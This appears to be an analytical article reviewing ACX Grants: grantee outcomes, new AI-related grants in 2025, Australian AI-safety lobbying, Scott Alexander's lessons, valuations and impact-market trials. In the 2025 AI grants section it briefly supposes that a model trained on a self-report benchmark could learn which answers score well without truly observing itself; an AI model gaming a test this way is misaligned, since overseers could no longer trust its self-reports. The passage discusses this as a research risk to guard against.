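It is also unclear whether the grants made the moves more likely. Sklar, a Stanford statistician worried by GPT-4, could have entered the field without Alexander's help. But Alexander's grant and the larger one from the FTX Future Fund helped him build a team that changed fields together. The grants may even have delayed the move by giving him a good reason to keep working on drug trials. S's campaign may have provided useful experience and contacts for policy work, or just taken up time.

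It would be fairer to count a grantee's later job as a success of the grant only if there is some evidence that the grant contributed to it. Talented people usually end up doing something worthwhile, so a funder who picks them would rarely fail if every admirable later job counted. There is some evidence that the grant contributed in the case of Sklar's team, but no public evidence in the case of S. Both projects therefore count as "changed course". Counting them as delivered would raise the 2021 cohort's delivered share from 48% to 53%.

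### New AI grants in 2025

In 2025 Alexander began to fund specific research on AI models. The award list on Astral Codex Ten includes $15,000 for Adam Morris, who wants to train language models to report honestly how they make decisions. Morris and his collaborators had already found signs that models can do this to some extent and may improve with training.

For such a test, researchers could train a model to choose flats by giving natural light twice as much weight as size, without ever stating the rule in words. They would then ask it how much each feature matters to its choices. If its answers are accurate for this rule and many other hidden rules, it has some ability to describe its own decision process.

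Morris plans to build a benchmark for this ability and see what happens when models are trained to do well on it. Reliable self-reports could help people check whether a model's written reasoning matches what it actually does. But a model might learn which answers score well without getting any better at observing itself, so the researchers would need to test it on kinds of decisions absent from its training.

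David Rozado received $50,000 to measure political bias in language models and look for ways to reduce it. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, is helping him. One of Rozado's tests checks whether a model judges a study's methods consistently when the results favour different political views. For instance, researchers could show a model two versions of a minimum wage study that differ only in whether they find job losses. If the model repeatedly criticises the methods more harshly when the result favours one side, it may be biased.

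Unequal treatment isn't always bias, though, because a careful reader looks harder for mistakes in a study that contradicts a hundred good ones. Rozado's tests will be most convincing on questions where the existing evidence is balanced, or if they cover only flaws that are unrelated to the result.

Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 for computing time to produce about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI behaves well. Some critics argue that stories about dangerous AI end up in training data and teach models to behave dangerously. Alexander had written a sceptical post about this theory with his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They ended it by suggesting, as a joke, that if the theory were true, someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about good AI. Silverbook then offered to do it.

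Each novel costs about a dollar. At 80,000 words each, 5,000 novels would total 400 million words, or one word in 25,000 in a training set of 10 trillion. Even that small a share might have some effect, because few of the other words are about how an AI should behave. But AI companies would first have to include the novels in their training data, and Alexander and Silverbook hadn't yet worked out how to arrange that. Silverbook can therefore deliver everything he promised without testing the theory.

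Bengusu Ozcan received $30,000 for work at the Centre for Future Generations, which writes scenarios about advanced AI and explains them to EU policymakers. The money covers office costs, administration and a dashboard of figures to go with the presentations. Alexander funded it because the American response to *AI 2027* encouraged him. *AI 2027* was a similar project he had worked on himself, so he knew the method well but also had a reason to think highly of it. It will be easy to see whether Ozcan's team produces the scenarios and the dashboard, but much harder to find out whether they changed what any policymaker did.

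### Good Ancestors and Australian policy

The fifth AI grant of 2025 was $65,000 for Good Ancestors, the lobby group that Alexander considers one of his best investments. Its history with ACX began in 2021 with the $90,000 for a year of Nathan Ashby's time. Ashby knew several Australian federal politicians well and wanted to use his experience for effective altruism, by either lobbying them or teaching others to lobby.

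By late 2022 Ashby, Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings had founded the Institute for Effective Policy. They were trying to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion disaster fund so some of the money would go towards longer-term risks. The government had also invited them to a national summit on resilience. Alexander doesn't mention what happened to the amendment in his 2025 follow-up.

In 2024 Ashby recommended Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors to continue the work, and Alexander gave Sadler $65,000. Including the 2025 award, ACX has committed $220,000 to lobbying in Australia.

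Alexander has described the connection between the two groups in different ways. In the 2024 award list, he described Sadler only as Ashby's colleague. In June 2025 he called Good Ancestors the organisation he had founded with the first grant, under a new name and new leaders. In October 2025 he wrote that Ashby's work had "eventually evolved (it's complicated)" into Good Ancestors. The difference affects how much credit the first grant deserves. If Good Ancestors had separate origins, the $90,000 supported its cause and perhaps its staff, but didn't create it.

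Good Ancestors has done enough advocacy to count its 2024 grant as delivered. It says the grant helped it give evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and that it was the only non-profit to testify in person. It also advised the government on cybersecurity, biosecurity and consumer law. Before the 2025 election, it was preparing to tell voters where the parties stood on AI safety.

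Alexander claimed much more for the group in June 2025. He credited it with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with several organisations concerned with existential risk, and possibly with winning tax deductions for donations to some effective altruist causes. He estimated that his grantees had moved the government from a 50th- to a 60th-percentile outcome in how seriously it took existential risk from AI.

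Australian policy might have developed in many ways without the lobbyists. If 100 of them were ranked from least to most concerned about AI, Alexander thinks the lobbyists moved the country about ten places up from the middle. If the possibilities follow a bell curve, that is a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small change. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbyists.

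The public record offers only indirect evidence. Alexander didn't name the declaration, but he may have meant the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia signed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China, also signed it, so Australia would very probably have done so without any lobbying. Good Ancestors may have made officials more enthusiastic, but the signature is poor evidence of that.

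Later decisions are more informative, because governments differed more on them. Good Ancestors expected Australia to work on an AI Act in 2025. In November 2024, a Senate committee had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, but the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. However, in November 2025 the government had announced a national AI safety institute, two years after Britain set up its own. Alexander had hoped for such an institute because he thought it would significantly expand a field with little money by government standards.

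One disappointment and one success fit a 50th-percentile outcome as well as a 60th-percentile one. The announcement of the institute doesn't show who persuaded the ministers, and Australia could have followed Britain's example without a lobby group. The evidence shows that Good Ancestors has had access to politicians. It has plausibly influenced their decisions, but Alexander's estimate of how much is a guess.

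He has two other reasons for thinking that Australia matters even though the leading AI companies are elsewhere. Australia has a say in international standards, and companies usually obey the rules of a large enough market if they aren't too burdensome. If Australia demanded something expensive, though, a company might withhold its product there. In October 2025 he added that Australia is a good base for building influence in the small Pacific island nations, which together have many votes in international bodies.

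Alexander thought that Good Ancestors' achievements alone went "a substantial way to paying back the cost of all ACX Grants", then about $3 million. At $5,000 per life, the malaria charity could have saved 600 people with that money. If "a substantial way" means half, the lobbying would have to be worth 300 lives. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing the chance of one by about 1 in 27 million would be enough. Anyone who thinks Australia has some influence on AI safety could accept that figure. But the same calculation would justify almost any grant with a small chance of making AI safer, so it gives no particular reason to fund lobbyists in Australia.

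## What Scott Alexander concluded after two rounds and $3 million

In June 2025, Alexander ended his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten with lessons from the first two rounds, using Good Ancestors as one of his main examples. He expressed doubts about most of the lessons and invited more experienced grantmakers to comment. The lessons are his impressions of 73 projects, which he didn't sort by type to count how each type had done.

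### Lobbyists, animal charities and scientists

Lobbying and advocacy groups impressed him most. Besides Good Ancestors and the kidney campaign, he named the Good Science Project, which works on how the US government funds research. He thought it had significantly improved science. He also gave the land value tax campaigners part of the credit for bills making such a tax slightly easier to introduce in a handful of states.

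The campaigners' update supports a weaker claim. One Maryland bill had passed the state senate, but the session ended before it became law. It would have let Baltimore tax land within a mile of rail corridors, an area with half the city's land value. New York had a bill covering five cities, and the group was only monitoring developments in Minnesota and Virginia. The Good Science Project sent no update. None of the four groups had yet got a national law passed.

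Alexander saw the danger of overrating lobbying projects, because lobbyists are naturally better than scientists at sounding successful, and politicians like to make visitors feel heard even when they won't change any policy. Some grantmakers had also told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better ones. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten dismisses such arguments unless they come with a detailed case, because critics can say the same of almost any achievement. That rule is sensible for outsiders, but the grantmakers may have had a detailed case they didn't share.

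Animal welfare groups also stood out. Future For Fish, which asks Turkish fish producers to reduce crowding and stun fish before slaughter, said its largest agreement covered more than 30 million fish. Alexander didn't know how to judge such numbers, and asked, "How many chickens should a good animal welfare grant save?" So many animals live on farms, and so few people work on their welfare, that even an ordinary group might help a million of them without noticeably reducing the problem. Comparing charities would help. Future For Fish claims to help 100 fish per dollar, which is impressive if similar groups help 10 but disappointing if they help 1,000. Alexander had such a benchmark for human lives but not for animals.

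Alexander was most ambivalent about science. Many of the scientists could point to published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything useful. An unpaid adviser to one project, who was second author on its survey on human challenge trials, agreed in the comments that nobody could evaluate the paper on its own, because any future trial would have many causes. The adviser added that the difficulty of measuring an effect doesn't mean the effect is small.

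Another commenter thought a small programme would struggle with science. A single paper can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and one graduate student up to $100,000 a year, so a typical ACX grant doesn't buy much. Specialists also review research proposals already, and the scientists who approach a blogger may be the ones the specialists turned down. The commenter recommended doing what some foundations do, which is to pay for early data and fund a second year only if the scientist applies for a federal grant. Alexander would then get a specialist verdict on each project fairly soon, but his programme would depend on the judgement of the institutions whose oversights he hoped to correct.

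### Did credentials predict success?

Alexander found it disappointing that grants to "legibly-credentialled people operating in high-status ways" had usually done better than bets on small startups, whether companies or charities. His example was Innovate Animal Ag. Its founder had studied at Yale and worked as an engineer at Google, and the group already had a *New York Times* profile and money from Open Philanthropy. Several promising members of the blog's community had been about to turn their ideas into startups "any day now" and then floundered. He noted that Manifold, one of his greatest successes, had started out the same way. He also wondered whether he was just annoyed because obviously good grants are boring.

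If he is right, this is evidence for his 2022 benchmark rule of funding prestigious people whom other prestigious people like. But he gave only one example of a credentialed success and didn't say which other grantees he counted as credentialed. Some of the best-known grantees are hard to classify that way. Nathan Ashby, whose work led to Good Ancestors, was a regular in the blog's comment section and also a veteran lobbyist. Lars Doucet, who co-founded Valuebase, had written guest posts. Several projects at famous universities, including the Stanford biosecurity centre and the stroke gel at Duke, have no clear final result. Relevant experience may have mattered more than a degree from Yale.

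A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander had partly chosen grantees by their credentials, which biased the comparison. Suppose 10% of applicants with credentials and 10% of those without have excellent projects, but Alexander recognises excellence more easily in people with credentials. He funds 10 of 100 credentialed applicants, and six succeed. He funds 20 of 500 others, and six of those succeed. The success rates are 60% and 30%, although the two pools are equally good.

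This wouldn't mean he should fund more people with credentials. In this example, only four of the 90 credentialed applicants he rejected had excellent projects (4%), compared with 44 of the 480 other rejected applicants (9%). He would gain more from specialists who could help him find those 44.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If a good degree counted in an applicant's favour, people without one needed stronger proposals to win, and their projects should have done better. If those projects did worse anyway, Alexander may have given credentials too little weight. Without the evaluators' scores, nobody can tell which bias was larger.

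Other readers disagreed about what to learn from investors, who also favour graduates of elite universities. One argued that investors have a strong financial reason to use whatever predicts success. Another replied that investors may just prefer people like themselves, and that venture capital as a whole earns less than an index fund.

#### Who needed the money

Alexander was puzzled that Innovate Animal Ag had needed his grant. Its founder replied in the comments that the group looked obviously good to Alexander but not to most donors. It works with the egg industry, which some animal advocates consider heretical, and most people who give to animal causes care mainly about pets. The founder estimated that about 90% of the usual animal welfare donors wouldn't fund the group. It could perhaps have raised the money elsewhere, but more slowly, and other donors might have pushed it towards less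 effective work. It had also hired several people who found it through the blog.

This account is plausible, though it comes from someone with a reason to be grateful, and it suggests that the grant saved the group time. A less established team may have more to gain. Suppose a credentialed group has a 60% chance of success if funded and none otherwise, and a two-thirds chance of finding the same sum elsewhere. A grant then adds 20 percentage points to its chance of success. A startup with a 30% chance of success if funded and a one-fifth chance of finding the money elsewhere gains 24 points, so it is the better choice even though it is more likely to fail.

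Manifold shows how large the effect on a new team can be. One of the Grugett brothers commented that they would never have built the site without Alexander or his competition. They got the idea while reading Alexander's posts on prediction markets, and the competition was their first project with Austin Chen. The three had barely met in person when the startup investor Y Combinator interviewed them and turned them down. They built a first version by Christmas 2021, and Alexander's announcement immediately brought hundreds of users. By this account, the call for applications helped more than the $20,000 because it prompted the three to start.

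Alex Toussaint, who makes the mosquito drones, said on Astral Codex Ten that no French venture capital firm would have given him similar support. In his experience, investors look for polished slides and a quick route to a billion-dollar sale, while ACX rewards an obsession with a problem.

#### Successes that are easier to see

Alexander may also hear about the successes of prestigious grantees more often. Innovate Animal Ag had newspaper coverage and an outside evaluation. Spencer Greenberg's team, by contrast, had been repeating psychology studies for years without Alexander noticing, although he tries to follow Greenberg's work. He asked whether psychologists knew of the project, and the one who answered on Astral Codex Ten had never heard of it.

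If two groups of 20 grantees each have ten successes, but the funder hears of nine in one group and six in the other, their success rates will appear to be 45% and 30%. Alexander had no update from 18 of his 73 projects, which is more than enough to produce a gap of that size. The credentials lesson is therefore a reasonable hunch about which grants produce results that a funder will notice, but weaker evidence about which people do the best work.

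### Speed, clear writing and early doubts

Alexander also came to value people who work fast. He once asked two or three teams about something he needed, and Manifold's founders had built it and were pestering him to try it before some of the others had replied. He reasoned that because everything takes ten times longer than people expect, only someone who works ten times faster than expected can finish in a reasonable time.

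Alexander recalled hearing, perhaps from the investor Paul Graham, that founders who later succeed answer their emails within minutes. He admits that he sometimes takes a week or two to answer emails himself. A commenter traced the claim about founders to Sam Altman, who wrote a program to compare founders' reply times when he worked at Y Combinator. Altman remembered that the best founders took minutes on average and the bad ones took days. Another commenter warned that reply times would stop being informative once applicants knew Alexander was tracking them. The same commenter wrote that frightened students in some university labs answer their professor at all hours without being better scientists.

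Alexander observed that many of the most successful grants had succeeded quickly or soon looked promising. This is partly because he asked before slow projects such as oxfendazole had had time to succeed.

Applicants who wrote well tended to be good bets, while people who were hard to understand often disappointed Alexander, even if their ideas seemed good. He called this lesson "really self-serving", since he is a writer. Clear writing helps a founder recruit staff and raise money, but good writers also send better updates, which may make their results look better than they are. Anyone can now have a language model write a fluent application, so applications will be less informative about the applicant than they were in 2021.

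His most practical lesson was that he should have taken his own doubts more seriously. He had sometimes funded a project because he liked the idea, while suspecting that it would reach an interesting intermediate stage and then stall. He was right in almost every case. He didn't list the cases, but several grants fit. The forecasting search engine Metaforecast, for example, is still online, but its new dashboards never caught on, and its developer suggests that a rival may now be better. The open-source vaccine group RaDVaC is another likely case.

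Alexander couldn't rule out that such projects had done good in ways he couldn't measure. A volunteer who had given RaDVaC's vaccine to about 40 people made a similar point in the comments. The volunteer had helped bring the group's proposal to senior officials in several countries, but none would sponsor a trial. Those involved had known from the start that it was unlikely to succeed.

A strict rule against doubtful projects would also have excluded Manifold and Valuebase, which make up most of the startup value in Alexander's own estimate. He had serious doubts about both when he funded them. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) records similar doubts, still unresolved, about the mosquito drones. Such doubts are probably a better reason to keep a grant small than to refuse it. Manifold's grant was $20,000, and RaDVaC's was $100,000.

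### Pricing the grants like an investor

Alexander then asked whether the two rounds had been worth their cost of about $3 million. His first answer on Astral Codex Ten treated ACX as an investor. He estimated that the startups they had funded were worth about $50 million. Pre-seed funders, the earliest investors in a company, usually get about 5% of it, so ACX would have held shares worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be startups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they were "worth" four times as much, or $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million, about four times the cost. He called this a sanity check rather than a real number.

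The $50 million comes from three companies. Alexander valued Manifold at $22 million and Trevor Klee's drug company, Highway Pharmaceuticals, at $5 million, and Valuebase made up the rest. He thought the total might be as high as $100 million but chose the bottom of the range because the figures were old and Manifold had struggled to find revenue. The Highway figure was the valuation cap from a 2022 fundraising campaign, which is the highest company value at which investors' money would turn into shares and not necessarily a price anyone paid.

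His figures for Valuebase contradict each other. He gave $14 million as both its value and the amount it had raised, but suggested in a footnote that it was worth "mid 9 digits". That would be about $500 million, ten times his total for all the startups, so he probably meant eight digits. He also called Manifold the most valuable of the three, but if their values total $50 million, Valuebase must be worth $23 million.

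Klee pointed out in the comments that Valuebase had raised $14 million, and guessed that the company was worth three to five times as much, which would be $42 million to $70 million. Valuebase's two announced funding rounds total only $7.9 million, and the same multiple of that sum is $24 million to $40 million. Adding the other two companies brings the total to $51 million to $67 million, so Alexander's $50 million is reasonable if Manifold has kept its value.

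The 5% stake is more generous. A funder who got 5% of Manifold for $20,000 would have valued it at $400,000, which is possible for an untested website. But an early investor's stake shrinks as a company sells new shares. If Manifold later sold a fifth of itself twice, the 5% would fall to 3.2%. The table shows what both rounds together, including the charities, would be worth by Alexander's method for different stakes and company values.

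| Value of all the startups | 1% stake | 3% stake | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 million (Manifold worth nothing) | $1.4 million | $4.2 million | $7.0 million |
| $41 million (Valuebase worth $14 million) | $2.1 million | $6.2 million | $10.3 million |
| $50 million (Alexander's estimate) | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $100 million (top of his range) | $5.0 million | $15.0 million | $25.0 million |

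At $50 million, the rounds cover their cost if the stake is at least 1.2%. With a 3% stake, they still do so if either Manifold or Valuebase is worth nothing, since the two have nearly the same value in this estimate. If both failed, even a 5% stake would be worth only $1.25 million, all of it from Highway.

The last step of the calculation is the weakest. Alexander valued the charitable grants by multiplying the startups' result by four, with no evidence that the charities did as well as the startups. The value also depends on his estimate that one-fifth of the grants went to startups. Even if the charities themselves were no different, the method would value their grants at $22.5 million if the startups' share were a tenth, and at $5 million if it were a third.

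He said the result might be too high because much of the startup value came from a single outlier. He also said it might be too low because he had chosen grants for the good they might do, so any market value was a side effect. Market value is also a poor measure of that good, as the case of Valuebase shows.

### Finished results and hopes

Alexander's other answer was a list of achievements. He counted five as already accomplished:

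- better living or slaughter conditions for 30 million fish
- the creation of Manifold
- thousands of jobs in Rwanda and other developing countries
- Seattle's vote for instant-runoff voting
- between a few dozen and a few hundred lives saved in Nigeria

He separately listed four intermediate results: the Australian government's greater concern about AI, the kidney bill's progress in Congress, the 2 billion chicks that might avoid a painful death, and oxfendazole's progress through clinical trials. He ended with projects that had delivered little so far but still made him optimistic, such as the mosquito drones and a smartphone test for brain injuries.

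Even the first group isn't entirely finished. Seattle hasn't used its new voting method yet, and the figure for fish depends on producers keeping their promises. Only the figures for fish, jobs and lives saved measure direct benefits, and all three are based on the grantees' own reports or on modelling.

Lives saved are the easiest result to compare with the cost. The $3 million spent on both rounds would have saved about 600 people if it had gone to the malaria charity. If the Nigerian training saved 300 people and ACX deserved all the credit, that one grant did half as much good as the malaria charity would have done with the full sum. If it saved 30, it did a twentieth as much. The rest of the case for the grants depends on how much a reader values chickens, prediction markets and a small change in Australian policy.

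Two readers who praised the results on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about which projects mattered. One gave the AI safety work almost no weight and thought that one or two successes, such as Innovate Animal Ag, easily justified all the spending. The other thought the AI safety advocacy probably mattered far more than everything else, and was baffled by the project to stop male chicks from hatching.

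Alexander leaned towards continuing the programme, though he didn't think the case was obvious. He thought his list understated the results, because many projects needed more time and others had helped in ways that were hard to measure. But few grants had produced measurable benefits, since he mostly funded research and new charities, and many of the rest had led only to a report or a step towards a larger goal. He planned to show the results to the programme's funders, including experienced investors, and ask whether they thought they had got good value.

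He didn't publish their answers. But the next round awarded at least $1.65 million, more than the roughly $1 million he had expected to raise, so enough donors were evidently willing to pay for another attempt.

### What changed in 2025

Before opening that round, Alexander asked in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* whether he should fund companies at all. He reasoned that a company professional investors would back didn't need a grant, and one they would reject might not deserve funding from anyone. But he added that some companies aren't profitable enough for investors and are still worth supporting once their charitable effects are counted.

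He also asked whether to give companies money or invest in them. Profits could pay for later rounds, but investing would require legal work and expertise, and owning shares in one company might make him reluctant to help its competitors. It also bothered him that a charity he had funded might turn into a company and give shares to later investors but none to ACX.

Several Astral Codex Ten readers advised Alexander to stick to donations, warning that mixed motives and legal complications would cause trouble. One feared that the work would take time from the writing that had made the programme possible. A venture capitalist disagreed, arguing that people who have to set up a company and divide its ownership show more commitment. Many of Alexander's grantees had lost interest in their projects, and the venture capitalist thought these formalities would help.

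In the call for applications on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander announced that, as an experiment, some startups would get their money through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The funder pays now and usually receives shares when the company next sells some to investors. If the company fails before that sale, the funder usually gets nothing back. A SAFE has no interest or repayment date, but it often caps the company valuation used to calculate the funder's shares. With a cap of $1 million, a $50,000 SAFE would buy roughly 5% of the company, even if the new investors valued it at $10 million.

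Other applicants would receive convertible grants, which work like ordinary grants unless the project later becomes a startup, in which case ACX can claim a share. The programme, not Alexander personally, would own the claims and put any proceeds into future rounds. Applicants could refuse for any good reason, including that they didn't understand the agreement and it made them nervous. Alexander promised to keep choosing projects for their charitable value.

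Alexander estimated that a 5% claim on the earlier startups would have been worth $2.5 million on paper, enough for another round and a half of the 2025 size. But ACX couldn't spend that money until someone bought the shares. His own funds, which are also limited, came from cryptocurrency that readers had given him or advised him to buy, and he later reinvested them in AI stocks. He put $200,000 into the 2025 round, compared with the $250,000 he had planned for 2024, and expected he could afford about five more.

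Alexander had introduced some applicants to investors since the first round. In 2025 he posted a form for venture capitalists to sign up and describe what they wanted to fund, and a similar one for foundations. When he announced the winners in October, he was still trying to interest investors in a few projects. These introductions give good proposals that don't suit ACX another chance, and an investor's decision is also a useful second opinion.

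Some applicants wanted Alexander's public approval more than his money. He could approve every project without spending anything, but then his approval would be worthless. He let these applicants ask for $1 and warned them that this might be harder to get than $5,000.

The evaluators now covered more fields. In the award list on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thanked at least two people each for biology, health, development and forecasting, as well as three generalists. Trevor Klee, a grantee from the first cohort, advised on health. Three people evaluated AI proposals, including Oliver Habryka, who had helped assess the AI applications for the LTFF in 2021. That may be why Alexander could now fund specific AI research, after saying in 2024 that he couldn't judge it. About 100 other people volunteered but weren't needed.

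Alexander's choices only partly followed the June lessons. Good Ancestors and the kidney campaign received more money, and a Harvard professor got $78,000 for work on antibiotic resistance. Alexander also gave $60,000 to three early-career bloggers who want to campaign for free speech in Britain. He says he doesn't always expect much from projects to detect faked research, but Markus Englund convinced him because he had already shown that his software worked by testing it on published papers.

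## ACX impact markets: did investors pick the projects that judges later rated well?

Alexander has twice tested the impact market that he hoped would replace him as a judge of grants, both times with Manifund. The tests covered small forecasting projects in 2023 and applications that he had turned down in 2024.

In an impact market, investors fund a project by buying its impact certificates, hoping that a retroactive funder will buy them later if the project succeeds. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the example of a team that wants $50,000 to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway. He refuses to fund it because he expects the lobbying to fail. Two investors disagree, and each pays $25,000 for half the certificates. The law passes, and an animal charity decides it would have paid $75,000 for such a law, so it buys all the certificates for that amount. Each investor receives $37,500,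 a profit of 50%.

If the law hadn't passed, both investors would have lost their whole investment. At these prices, investing is profitable on average only if the lobbying has more than a two-thirds chance of success. Investors make or lose money depending on whether they can recognise such projects. The charity pays only for successes, and it pays more for them than the project cost. The main question about such a market is whether its investors predict success better than a grantmaker would.

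### The 2023 forecasting round

In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander promised to spend $20,000 or three times the sum invested, whichever was less, on certificates after 1 September 2023. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update*, he reported that an anonymous donor had offered another $20,000, which he would accept only if he saw enough good work to buy. Only accredited investors could take part, meaning people with more than $1 million or an income of at least $200,000 a year. The FTX Future Fund had obtained a legal opinion that impact markets were lawful under that restriction, but Alexander didn't fully trust the opinion because he believed the lawyers worked for FTX.

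Manifund lists 29 projects under the round. Eighteen found investors, who spent $33,220 in all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*. Alexander didn't publish the total number of investors. He gave the number for only four projects, which had one, three, four and six investors.

Six months later, five judges put a dollar value on each project, and Alexander offered the median. The judges included Alexander, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen, and Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster. At the median price, only one of the 18 projects made its investors a profit. Alexander and Chen then paid more than the median for two others they especially liked, OPTIC and Manifolio. This raised the total from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

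The table covers five of the 18 projects and one that found no investors. Some prices are calculated from the size of the share that investors bought.

| Project | Investors' price for the whole project | Final value of the whole project | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Morawski's rationality course | $300 | $7,500 | 25 times their money |
| OPTIC (student forecasting tournament) | $5,000 | $9,200 | 84% profit |
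| Manifolio (betting calculator) | $5,333 | $9,200 | 73% profit |
| Study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 | 33% loss |
| Subsidies for markets on Polymarket | $8,000 or more | Less than $2,000 | Loss of over 75% |
| Base Rate Times (forecast news site) | No buyers at $20,000 | $6,000 | None |

Morawski taught a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. He expected about ten students and got 60. He had sold all his certificates to one investor, Benjamin Cosman, for $300, so Cosman received the whole $7,500 payout. OPTIC's first tournament attracted 31 competitors, and its organisers were already planning three more. Manifolio calculates how much of their play money Manifold users should stake on a bet. David Rhys-Bernard's study collected 25,000 forecasts of the long-term results of seven experiments and found that forecasters greatly overestimate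 how closely long-run outcomes follow short-run ones.

Alexander named the final values of six funded projects, including $1,000 for an impact market in India and $300 for a podcast. These six values total $29,200, which leaves $1,925 for the other twelve projects, including the Polymarket subsidies.

Alexander compared the $33,220 that investors spent with the $31,125 that he and the donor paid. This overstates the investors' returns, because the payments also covered certificates that founders had kept. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio received $4,324 in total, so investors got back at most about $26,800, a loss of at least 19%. Without the extra $10,000 for those two projects, investors would have lost more than 40%.

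### Did the prices predict the values?

Investors' prices implied that the 18 projects were worth $45,000 together, but Alexander had said he would spend no more than $40,000. At those prices, investors as a group would have lost money even if they had ranked every project perfectly, so a loss alone doesn't show that they chose badly.

The differences between prices are more informative. Investors valued OPTIC and Manifolio, two of the three projects that did best, at $5,000 or more, compared with an average of no more than about $1,800 for the 13 funded projects missing from the table. But nobody offered more than $300 for Morawski's course, which had the highest median, and the judges considered the project that attracted the most money nearly worthless.

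One project carried out its plan to subsidise betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen pointed out that about $7,400 of the project's $8,000 in funding came from a relative of the founder. He considered this closer to a founder keeping the certificates than to an outsider judging the project good. Excluding the relative's money, investors put in about $25,800 in total and, thanks to the extra payments, roughly broke even at best.

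The market also failed to fund the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel, valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which he couldn't claim because he had never raised money in the round. Alexander counted this against the market, since an ordinary grant could have covered Marcel's costs. But the investors were right to refuse at that price, because they would have lost 70% of their money. Marcel had mispriced his project, as had Morawski, who asked too little.

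Not all the investors were trying to make a profit, either. Domenic Denicola, who bought two-thirds of OPTIC for $3,306 and received $6,072, wrote that he was quite prepared to lose the money. He chose projects by asking whether Alexander would like them and whether they would matter if they succeeded. Another investor, who had raised $85 million for his own companies, put in $2,000 and got back $1,489. He rated the round 9 out of 10, while Alexander gave it a 4. He had paid no attention to how much others were investing and had treated the money partly as charity, so the price he paid was partly a donation and partly a forecast.

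### How far to trust the judges

A reader compared the prices with each judge's separate valuation. For nine of the 18 projects, all five judges gave a value below the price. If a price is right and each judge is equally likely to guess too high or too low, all five will guess too low only 1 time in 32. It happened for half the projects, which is good evidence that investors overpaid for many of them, unless the judges shared some reason to value projects too low.

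For the other nine projects, at least one judge thought that investors had paid less than the project was worth. The reader noted that investors would have made money on all nine if each judge had bought separately, because the highest bidder sets the price. The investor who had raised $85 million made the same point about company sales. But by the same arithmetic, at least one of five judges will overvalue a project 97% of the time, so paying the highest valuation would reward investors for the judges' errors.

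The judges sometimes disagreed widely, as they did about Devansh Mehta's project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. The median valuation was $1,000, but Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects together. He thought it had a 5% to 10% chance of being worth over $1 million. Chen found $50,000 ludicrous as the value of what Mehta had built so far, but fairly reasonable as the value of a 5% chance of $1 million.

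Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because the judges had to predict the future of his unfinished project after only six months. Retroactive funding is supposed to spare funders the predictions that grantmakers have to make. Alexander therefore offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of up to $10,000, with nothing if the project failed. Even if success would bring the full $10,000, waiting is the better bet only if they think success is more than 10% likely.

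The valuation of Morawski's course was also largely a prediction. Alexander supposed that three years of classes might produce nine committed effective altruists, about half of whom would have joined the movement anyway. If two of the rest each did $100,000 worth of good, the course would be worth $200,000, though he wrote $100,000. He then discounted this heavily because the commitment might not last and the course had little to do with forecasting. Most judges chose a figure between $5,000 and $10,000. Chen dissented, thinking the course fell outside the round's subject. Several readers were uneasy that judges sympathetic to effective altruism had given their highest median to a project for recruiting more effective altruists. The judges' valuation made the course the round's most profitable investment, but a different panel could easily have valued it near zero.

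### Chen's comparison with the 2021 grants

Chen wrote in Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, his notes on the judging, that it was unclear how good the investors had been at picking winners. His sense was that they, himself included, were "not very" good at it. He thought Alexander had chosen better for the 2021 cohort, at least in the quality of the median grantee.

Chen had an interest in both sides of this comparison, because his company, Manifold, was one of the 2021 grantees and he also ran the market. His opinion deserves some weight, although he didn't support it with a count of outcomes for either group.

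He also noted that the comparison may be unfair because the 2021 round offered much larger sums, which may have attracted more serious people or bought them more time. The average grant in 2021 was about $43,000, while the average mini-grant project raised about $1,850. One founder who had raised $540 admitted on Astral Codex Ten that he had released none of the promised code, data or paper, partly because he had overestimated how much of his time that sum could buy.

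The 2021 grantees also had almost two years to produce something by then, compared with six months for the 2023 projects. The median understates the value of a round in which a few projects account for most of it. The judges' figures imply that the median 2023 project was worth less than $400.

Chen's own first impressions were no better than the market's. He later decided that three projects, OPTIC, Manifolio and The Base Rate Times, accounted for almost all the value of the round. He remembered finding OPTIC very promising, but other investors outbid him for it. Manifolio had seemed too geeky, and he had assumed its developer would never finish anything, though he did buy some of the certificates. The Base Rate Times had looked to him like "a scam/too grandiose of a vision". Even a grantmaker with Chen's knowledge of forecasting would have rejected two of the three by following those impressions.

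He was more confident in his ranking of the projects than in his dollar figures, which he thought could be wrong by a factor of two. He also noticed that the amount a project had raised influenced his valuation of it. If other judges were influenced in the same way, their valuations moved towards the investors' prices, which makes the investors' choices look better than they should.

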